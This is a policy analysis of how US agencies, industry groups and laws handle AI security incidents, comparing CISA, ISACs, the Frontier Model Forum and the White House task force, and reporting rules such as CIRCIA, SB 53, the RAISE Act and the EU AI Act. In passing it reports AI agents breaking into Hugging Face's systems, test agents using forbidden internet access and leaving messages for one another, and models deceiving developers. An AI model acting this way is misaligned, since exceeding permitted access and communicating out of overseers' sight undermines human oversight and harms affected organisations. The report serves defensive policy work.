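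A larger group is more likely to leak. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking a flaw during an embargo, the chance that at least one of them does is about 39%. With ten organisations it is about 10%. Coordinators keep the group small for this reason, although in practice members are not equally likely to leak, and one careless member may be riskier than 40 careful ones.

Flaw reports can leak even if no member discloses them. A programmer may put a fix into public code before the agreed date, or a thief may break into the place where the reports are stored. Moussouris calls a central store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot", and the government's security record gives her some support. She notes that CISA left access keys for its Amazon cloud account in a public GitHub repository for six months. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken,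 2026) reports a breach of a Treasury system, though no public evidence connects it to Gold Eagle.

Officials can fairly point out that reports of these flaws are already in hundreds of companies' inboxes, some of which are poorly protected, but a thief would have to break into those inboxes one at a time. Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by storing only what it needs to match duplicates, leaving working attack code with each product's maker, and deleting reports once most users have installed the fix.

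A government might also keep a flaw secret for its own use. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and an unpatched flaw can help it spy. It reportedly used one Windows flaw for years before telling Microsoft. Hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the tool to cripple unpatched computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

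Since 2017 the US government has had a published procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence or police work. The order's paragraph on the clearinghouse neither mentions this procedure nor bans using reported flaws for spying. Even if no reported flaw is used that way, a foreign researcher who doubts the NSA's motives may refuse to send anything to a body that consults it.

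A simple safeguard for ordinary software is for whoever finds a flaw to tell the maker before the government, or at the same time, and set a date for publication. An agency could still exploit the flaw for a few weeks, but it could not stop the repair.

This safeguard is weaker for the December discovery because there is no single maker to tell. The NSA's advice to switch quickly suggests it wants to protect American networks, but it could still use the weaknesses against foreign networks that switch later. Anthropic and OpenAI could limit that advantage by setting a date for naming the affected algorithms and briefing independent cryptographers and more foreign governments before then.

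## Which body should bring industry and government together

Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic discovery to the US government because no single company could repair the weakness. A developer with a more ordinary incident has to choose whom to tell. It could contact CISA, an ISAC, someone it knows at the NSA or other developers directly. Since October 2026, it has also been able to contact a White House task force that wants to hear from AI companies.

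### What a mailing list cannot do

Suppose a criminal uses three AI models, each from a different provider, to help him break into a dental records company. The first maps the company's network, the second writes attack code and the third drafts convincing emails to its staff. Each provider sees only one fairly harmless part of the attack. A mailing list could spread a warning once somebody had understood the attack, but it would not help anyone piece it together.

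A coordinator would first have to verify its members, because criminals would want to read their discussions. It would need to check that each person works on a company's security team, and remove people promptly when they change jobs. It would also have to keep what providers tell it confidential, since no provider will name its customers in front of competitors.

To combine their evidence, the providers could each send the coordinator a fingerprint of the phone number behind every suspicious account. A match would show that one person probably held all three accounts. But there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer can try them all until it finds the one that produces a given fingerprint. To prevent this, the providers would have to mix a secret key into the calculation and keep the key from the coordinator.

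The providers may know only the victim's internet address. The coordinator then has to identify the victim and reach someone there who will believe a warning from a stranger.

Finally, the companies have to act at the same time. If one provider closes the criminal's account early, he can move his work elsewhere and delete the evidence. The coordinator could set a time for all three to suspend his accounts and for the company that hosts his server to copy and disconnect it.

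### CISA and JCDC

On paper, CISA is the strongest candidate. JCDC already brings together AI developers, cloud companies, security firms and foreign agencies, and a company that reports through the DHS process gets the 2015 Sharing Act's protection from lawsuits. Unlike any private group, CISA can also use a 2021 law to subpoena an internet provider to identify a customer whose vulnerable equipment is related to critical infrastructure. For example, it could find out which hospital is using a particular IP address.

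JCDC's most measurable work concerns ransomware. Researchers who spot criminals inside a network before its files are locked can tip off JCDC, whose staff warn the owner. CISA counted more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. This is good evidence that the agency could reach victims in time for them to act, although the count does not show how many victims stopped the attack.

No official review appears to have measured JCDC's overall results. The DHS inspector general found in January 2024 that CISA had not worked consistently with the Environmental Protection Agency and the water industry, so its partnerships were uneven even before the cuts.

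More than a thousand employees had left CISA by June 2026, including key experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. An industry source told Axios that the remaining employees did not seem empowered to work with companies or other agencies as they used to. That could be as harmful as the departures, because a joint response needs people who can agree to something on the phone.

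CISA is now trying to rebuild. In September, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that new staff were close to arriving. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and the agency planned to hire at least 600 more. If all of them joined, they would roughly replace the thousand employees who left, but not their contacts or experience. However, the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut as many as 766 full-time employees and up to $707 million, according to Axios, so it is unclear whether CISA could afford to keep the new staff.

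Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive whom Trump has nominated as CISA director, did little to clear this up. *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reports that he avoided those subjects at his Senate hearing on 19 November.

The agency is choosing more carefully whom it helps. Starks (2026) reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that it has picked about 100 vital infrastructure companies for targeted talks on security. It has also given itself a year to review its services, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. Setting priorities is a sensible way to use a small staff. However, McKay (2026) writes in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has scaled back its assistance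 to infrastructure operators, and a company outside the chosen hundred may wonder whether it can still get help.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on DHS to work with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, to set up an AI-ISAC. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. The best argument for it is that a fault in one model can affect a bank, a hospital and an airport that belong to different ISACs. An AI-ISAC could put all three in touch with the model's developer.

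In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue". Officials were still circulating a draft memo with several options, and he knew of no launch date. He said the most important part was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group". The largest developers arguably already had such a group, the Frontier Model Forum.

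As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced either the AI-ISAC's opening or a decision to drop the plan. In the meantime, it has launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws and the White House task force. If the AI-ISAC opened now, it would have to find work that those two don't already do.

Who leads the centre matters because members of an ordinary ISAC decide what information leaves it, which is much of the reason they speak openly there. If DHS ran the centre, it might be closer to a second JCDC.

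A centre that relied on federal money could also lose it. In 2010, DHS designated the Multi-State ISAC as the main source of monitoring and threat information for state and local governments. DHS suspended funding for it in 2025, although Congress had required the payments, according to a letter from the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer (Senate Democrats, 2026). Schumer opposes the administration, but the loss of funding is real, and the Multi-State ISAC now charges its members. A similar fee might keep a small clinic from joining, though a large AI developer would hardly notice it.

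### The existing ISACs' case

IT-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for the information technology industry, thinks the government should not build a separate centre for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is just one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has proposed a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing centres look at all threats together, so they can tell members which ones deserve attention first. They also exchange information across industries through the National Council of ISACs.

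IT-ISAC's most persuasive point is that the government can already send these centres whatever it knows about AI threats, including sensitive intelligence, through processes that both sides trust. A new centre would need staff, secure systems and membership contracts before it could share any warnings. The slow progress of the AI-ISAC since July 2025 supports this argument.

The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems. A poisoned fraud model is not an attacker's tool, and neither were OpenAI's agents when they entered Hugging Face's systems. To handle such cases, an ISAC needs people who understand how models fail, and the developers need to take part. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members.

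IT-ISAC mentions committees and special interest groups where members discuss AI threats, but gives no figures for how quickly a warning reaches members or how often they act on it. Such measurements are rare for information sharing in general. *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that several experts considered insufficient data sharing a key challenge for defenders who use AI tools. It lists better sharing of threat information as one of 16 options for policymakers. This supports improving information sharing, but does not show which body would do so best.

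AT&T, Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and other large companies founded their own group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, in February 2026, partly to prepare for a major crisis. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) links the alliance's creation to a loss of faith in federal help. A rural water utility can't pay for its own coordination as these companies can, and it would be worse off if they lost interest in the public system.

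### The NSA, the Commerce Department and the developers

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 within the part of the agency that works with defence contractors and other companies. The centre can use secret intelligence, so it may learn that a foreign government plans to steal a model before the developer notices. It is much less suited to contacting victims. Most hospital security staff have no clearance to read classified reports, and a company with foreign customers may not want to give its logs to a spy agency.

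CAISI, by contrast, understands models and has a good relationship with developers, but its work is testing models and developing standards, and it has no emergency desk. In 2025 its researchers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine with another technique to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The case shows that government experts and a developer can work well together on a flaw that both can reproduce in a laboratory, but it is little evidence of how CAISI would cope with a live attack on 40 companies. According to the Brennan Center, the June 2026 order made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up a new classified process for testing models, so CAISI may also have to share its specialty of model testing.

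Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern. Including capabilities is particularly useful because the 2015 Sharing Act probably does not protect most test results about what a model can do. The Forum's members also hold the best evidence and can act on it immediately by suspending an account or changing a model.

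However, the Forum serves developers, and most victims of their models are not members. If a member's own agent breaks into a hospital, the member may be reluctant to tell its closest competitors. The Forum does not appear to have published how many warnings its members exchange, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the agreement has made.

| Body | Members | Legal footing | Information held | Power to act |
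|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and JCDC | Companies, US agencies and foreign governments | Congress created the agency; companies join JCDC voluntarily | Incident reports from many industries | Warns victims, can subpoena some customer records and give orders to civilian federal agencies |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | A proposal in the 2025 Action Plan | None yet | None yet |
| Existing ISACs | Mostly companies from one industry | Private bodies, some with written agreements with agencies | Attacks that members have seen | Warn members, who decide what to do |
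| NSA AI Security Center | NSA staff, who work with companies and allies | Part of a military intelligence agency | Secret intelligence on foreign attackers | Advises companies and passes on intelligence |
| CAISI | Government specialists, who work with developers by agreement | Part of the standards institute NIST; not a regulator | Test results and technical knowledge of models | Recommends fixes |
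| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | A private non-profit with a sharing agreement | Members' logs, threats and test results | Members can suspend users and change their own models |

None of these bodies could handle the dental records attack well alone. The best arrangement would probably be for CISA to take reports from anyone and for IT-ISAC to host a permanent AI group that includes the Forum's members. CISA would identify and call the victims while developers compared evidence in the AI group. The NSA and CAISI could join when a case needed intelligence or laboratory work. This requires no new organisation, but CISA would have to keep someone on duty who knows the developers and has the authority to make decisions. If CISA cannot do that, the group could still work through ordinary contacts with the FBI, although it would reach fewer victims.

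### The White House task force

President Trump announced a different kind of coordinator on 4 October 2026. His "Super Intelligence Force", named after the term he prefers for AI, is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

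- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity and other uses of AI that can both help and harm, and on control of models. Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*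 (Stan, 2026).

The task force has the president's attention, which CISA lacks. A developer that ignores an email from a junior official will probably return a call from Clayton. But Geller (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*) noted the day after the announcement that it had left out CISA. A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

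Their concern seems justified. CISA knows which pipeline company has staff on duty at night and which water utility has only one part-time technician, and none of the four leaders' agencies keeps track of such details across all industries. The choice of leaders may also make companies cautious. Ferguson's agency can sue a company for misleading consumers, so a developer might hesitate to describe a careless test to a group Ferguson helps lead.

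The administration's public replies have been general. In late November, White House spokesperson Liz Huston told Sabin that the administration was taking "a whole-of-government approach" to protecting digital infrastructure, and cited the creation of the task force as a sign of its commitment. The same week, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems.

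Andersen had given a more specific defence of his agency in June, when people doubted that it could carry out the president's new AI order. He told a conference that anyone searching the order for CISA's name would find it "all over". He expected CISA to help developers secure their models, use AI to defend networks, and advise businesses and states on managing AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The order does give CISA real work, but it came four months before the task force and doesn't explain why CISA has no visible part in that group. CISA may be contributing in private. If so, the government could easily say so and name a contact.

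Clayton has since also become national cyber director, after Sean Cairncross left the job in November. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intended to stay in the post until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official. Holding all these positions might let him settle disputes between agencies quickly. But he also runs the country's intelligence services, which may discourage the same companies that hesitate to deal with the NSA. A CISA official told Sabin that the government might end up ceding "the narrative back to the companies".

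### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and finance, and assigns an agency to work with each. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to add AI to the list and put CISA in charge of the new sector's cybersecurity. In a report described in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the group argues that so many industries rely on the same few models that one attack could disrupt several sectors at once.

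The designation would settle, at least officially, whom to call. Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, told CyberScoop that it brings services that are often free, including help with incidents, security software and real-time threat intelligence. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, prefers CISA as the lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries.

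Hayden expects a fight over which agency would lead, since the Treasury and the Commerce Department have both become prominent in AI policy. Supporters of a separate sector for space have also struggled because everyone in the government has to agree on a single lead agency. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, points out that the 16 existing sectors vary widely in how they work, so telling AI companies to function like the others would not give them a clear model.

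Both men still think the government will eventually treat the leading developers as critical infrastructure, so they disagree with the report mainly about the form this should take. The proposed sector is very broad, covering chips, data centres and hosting platforms as well as models, and a chip factory has little to contribute when somebody poisons a chatbot's training data. According to Hayden, ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so the agency could bring the largest developers into the information technology sector without waiting for a new one.

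A designation also does not guarantee lasting support. DHS designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, and election officials got their own ISAC the following year. The government stopped funding that ISAC in 2025. AI companies have more money than county election offices, but the smaller firms that build on their models may depend on free services that CISA is already reducing.

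### Britain's arrangement and the role of allies

Britain puts more of these functions in one place. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ but deals openly with companies and the public. Through the Industry 100 scheme, private-sector employees vetted by the NCSC work there part-time while their employers continue to pay them. They can tell NCSC analysts whether a warning would make sense to someone who runs a bank's network. A Similar arrangement would be useful for AI incidents, because a developer's engineer might recognise a model's behaviour much faster than an official could.

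The NCSC also signed an agreement with Britain's data protection regulator in 2023. The NCSC does not pass information about a company's incident to the regulator without first seeking the company's consent, and the regulator has said it will look favourably on companies that work with the NCSC. A company must still report a breach itself when the law requires it. Unlike the White House task force, this arrangement separates the body that helps companies from the body that fines them.

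In the year to August 2025, the NCSC helped with 429 incidents and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. As with CISA's ransomware warnings, these figures measure activity, not how much damage the agency prevented. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, so Britain has also had to connect its model experts with its incident responders. Britain's larger difficulty is that most leading developers are American. The NCSC can advise a British hospital to disconnect a model, but it may need the provider's cooperation, or the US government's help, to find out what the model did.

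That gives allied agencies an active role, and they already help to write guidance. CISA and the NCSC led the work on guidelines for secure AI development that agencies from 18 countries endorsed in 2023, and Britain and Australia contributed to the JCDC playbook. In an incident, CISA could send the NCSC a developer's warning if the sender's label allowed it, and the NCSC could alert British victims through its own channels. If a British victim found the first evidence, the NCSC could send it to CISA in the same way.

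American developers could speed this up by stating in their first report whether CISA may share it with foreign partners. Otherwise a British hospital may lose several hours because it is night in California and the developer's lawyer isn't available to give permission.

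## Voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting

Permission to pass on a warning is useful only if the developer sends one. United States law does not require developers to disclose most AI incidents, and staying silent often costs them less than reporting.

### What silence saves

Suppose that eleven developers each discover one new method of attack a year. Reporting a discovery costs the developer $3 million: $2 million for lawsuits and regulators' questions, and $1 million in staff time and lost customers. The developer gets help worth $0.5 million from CISA and others, so it loses $2.5 million overall. The warning saves each of the other ten developers $1 million. The eleven together would therefore gain $7.5 million from the report, but the only developer able to make it would lose money by doing so.

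*Legal protection* that removed all the legal costs would cut the sender's loss to $0.5 million. Reporting would still lose money, but a manager who wants to help might do it anyway.

*Reciprocity* changes more. If all eleven share, each receives ten warnings worth $10 million and ends the year $7.5 million ahead. A developer that listens and says nothing does even better, because it keeps the full $10 million. To stop this, the group can expel members that it catches hiding something. Reporting then pays if

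*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the developer's silence comes to light, *L* is what it then loses, and *C* is the net cost of reporting.

A *reporting duty* works the same way, with a fine as the loss. The table gives the smallest chance of being caught for not reporting at which reporting is the better choice.

| What a silent developer loses if caught | Without legal protection (*C* = $2.5 million) | With legal protection (*C* = $0.5 million) |
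|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reporting never pays | Reporting never pays |
| A year of the group's warnings ($10 million) | 25% | 5% |
| A $1 million fine | Reporting never pays | 50% |
| A $3 million fine | 83% | 17% |
| A $100 million fine | 2.5% | 0.5% |

These percentages are probably too high. A developer caught hiding an incident also faces the lawsuits it hoped to avoid, and most companies obey a clear law without calculating their chances of being caught. A duty to report may also make reporting less damaging, because customers have less reason to punish one developer for a report that every developer must make. But small fines do little by themselves, and legal protection makes every other measure work better.

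A developer can also reduce *p* by looking less carefully for incidents. If its duty to report begins when it discovers an incident, a developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and has less to report.

### The rules in force and the rules still pending

The US government relied on voluntary cooperation until two attacks persuaded Congress to require incident reporting. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers entered federal agencies' networks through a software update, and in 2021 ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links both attacks to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022.

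CIRCIA's reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), and CISA does not appear to have published it since. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

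California and New York have written separate rules for developers of *frontier models*, the models that take the most computing power to train. The table is based on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the summary of New York's RAISE Act in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The last column combines the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

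| | CIRCIA | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Final rule pending | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Many operators of critical infrastructure | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
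| Trigger | A serious cyber incident or a ransom payment | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Nearly the same as in California | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds serious security breaches, including stolen weights |
| Deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
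| Recipient | CISA | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar authorities in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, plus police or a similar authority in imminent danger | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; lawyers cannot use the report as evidence in a lawsuit | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
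| Penalty | No set fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and seek a court order | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's exemption from public records law. The state opened a registration website for large developers on 10 November. A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

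Both state laws in the table cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

The EU's code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents under the Act. But the Act defines these by the harm they cause, so the company could argue that a theft with no victims yet does not count. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have a separate reporting duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on those systems.

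California's condition that someone must die or be injured excludes most of the incidents of 2026. State officials said OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The state's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

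California's legislators could easily have written a broader trigger for reporting, since SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes stolen weights that lead to property damage. An earlier version of New York's bill went further. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* quotes a spokesman for the bill's Senate author saying that reports could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". The final version dropped this and largely copied California's definition.

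CIRCIA leaves a different gap because it requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. If a developer's agent breaks into a power company, the power company would have to report the incident, but the developer would have to report only if the agent had also compromised the developer's own systems and the rule covered the developer.

### A stolen model file, discovered on a Monday

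Suppose a large Californian developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that somebody copied the weights of its best model over the weekend. The developer sells the model in New York and Europe and has signed the EU code. It has no sign that anyone has used the stolen copy.

Three weeks later, on the morning of 22 February, police tell the developer that criminals used the copy to attack a clinic, and that a patient was seriously injured when the equipment failed.

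| Rule | Due after the theft | Due after the news of the injury |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing | 9 March |
| RAISE Act | Nothing | 25 February |
| CIRCIA | 4 February, if the final rule is in force and covers the developer | An update to that report |
| EU code | 6 February | 9 March |
| JCDC playbook | Nothing, though CISA would welcome a report | Nothing, though CISA would welcome a report |

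An American company could have to report an incident to the EU's AI Office on Saturday without having to report it to the US government, unless CIRCIA's rule has taken effect. The AI Office has no duty to tell CISA.

The 24-hour rules for imminent danger would not apply in the first three weeks, even if the developer thought the thieves were planning an attack. In both states, the rules cover only a *critical safety incident*, and a theft becomes one only after it has caused death or injury.

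The February reports to the two states also depend on luck. The thieves run the model on their own machines, so the developer has no logs of what they do with it. If the police hadn't recognised the model, the developer would not have known that it owed a report.

Developers might never share other facts about the theft with anyone. The thieves may have used a flaw in storage software that other developers also run. They may have tried two other developers first and failed, and those attempts would fall outside both state laws. If the developer had caught the thieves with half the file copied, it would not have to report anything to California or New York, even though the method had nearly worked.

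### A national standard

At the White House AI task force's meeting on 12 November, vice-chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, Reuters reported. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) relies on the same White House statement, which does not specify what would trigger a report or when it would be due, or make clear whether the standards would be binding.

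The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked agencies to design a framework for developers to work voluntarily with the government before releasing a model. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). That priority is reasonable for criminals, but a developer whose own agent has broken into a system may want legal advice before reporting the incident to the government.

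A voluntary national standard could still become binding in California. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal requirements are roughly as strict. A developer that opts to follow the federal document and then fails to do so violates the state law. New York's office can similarly accept federal rules. Developers could then report once, without Congress having to override either state's law.

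A weaker federal standard would not qualify, so replacing the state duties with one would probably require an act of Congress. Wiley notes that the administration wants a single federal AI law to replace the differing state laws. In September 2025, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill that would temporarily stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws, which could end the state reports before a federal replacement existed. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models, partly to gather evidence on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

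Neither bill appears to have become law. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

Agreeing on definitions may prove harder than settling the politics. In a June review of a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found key terms unclear. It compared "critical safety incident" with CIRCIA's reporting trigger, which officials had not settled four years after Congress passed the law.

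### What a duty could bring to light

Aviation offers a clear example of the harm that can follow when a near miss is not shared. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

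Other developers running similar tests could have used OpenAI's early warnings in May and June 2026. The developers' late disclosures that year make it hard to argue that companies will volunteer such facts when it matters.

Practices differed before those incidents too. In a review of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that OpenAI had formal response plans for AI safety incidents but found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Google may have had one that it did not publish, and a common reporting duty would at least remove that uncertainty.

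Data breach laws offer some measured evidence on compulsory reporting, because American states introduced them at different times and researchers could compare states with and without one. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. This modest gain may not carry over to AI, because breach laws require companies to warn the people whose data they lost, who can then cancel a card or watch their accounts. Under SB 53, developers report confidentially to a state office that has no duty to warn anyone else.

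### What a duty can spoil

Companies that fear a fine may report incidents they don't need to. Europe's rule requiring data breaches to be reported within 72 hours took effect in May 2018. By September, Britain's data protection regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned breaches too minor to report. In December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose important cyber incidents under a new heading in their filings. Several companies also used that heading for incidents they had not determined to be important, and an official asked them to report those under a different one.

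CISA could face this problem on a larger scale. Its 2024 proposal estimated that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce roughly 210,000 reports by 2033. Even if every report were justified, an agency short of experienced staff would need a reliable way to find the few that require same-day action.

Lawyers may also make the reports less useful. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with breaches, found that lawyers often discourage investigators from putting findings in writing because a court might later order the company to hand them over. This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits damages investigations, but companies have that fear whether or not they have to report, so the important question is whether a reporting duty comes with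 legal protection.

CIRCIA is better designed than SB 53 on this point. A company's opponents in court cannot use its CIRCIA report as evidence, and sending the report does not waive legal privilege. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't stop their use by the attorney general, the only person who can seek fines under the law. A cautious developer would therefore report on time under SB 53 but say as little as possible.

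Having to file multiple reports takes up time during an emergency. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Federal contractors that hold certain sensitive data will soon have another 72-hour deadline, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). A GAO panel heard again that one incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*, 2026).

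Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning CIRCIA's final rule with existing reporting duties, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot check this yet because the draft is not public, and Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how far CISA has changed its original proposal.

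### Protected reports of near misses

After the TWA crash, American aviation officials set up a scheme to collect reports of near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran it alone at first, in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Its analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings.

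A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must still notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. The total doesn't show how many accidents the scheme prevented, because aircraft and training also improved over the same years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, suggested that the state could keep a public register of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and medicine, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*.

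A protected scheme for AI could accept reports when an agent enters a system that its operator had put off limits, or when somebody gets past a control that guards a model's weights, even if nobody is harmed. OpenAI's team could have reported in late May, when it found agents with forbidden internet access. Other developers would then have known to check whether their own test agents could leave messages for one another.

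Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI reporting scheme would have to rely more on a promise not to penalise the sender.

Companies also differ from pilots, who fear for their own licences, because an engineer may want to report a near miss that the employer would prefer to keep quiet. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who reveal a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had found only a strange message board might not be protected.

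### One form for several agencies

A single form would spare a company from typing the same facts five times. New York's law requires its reporting system to ask for the same four things as California's, judging by the text that IRMI quotes:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model

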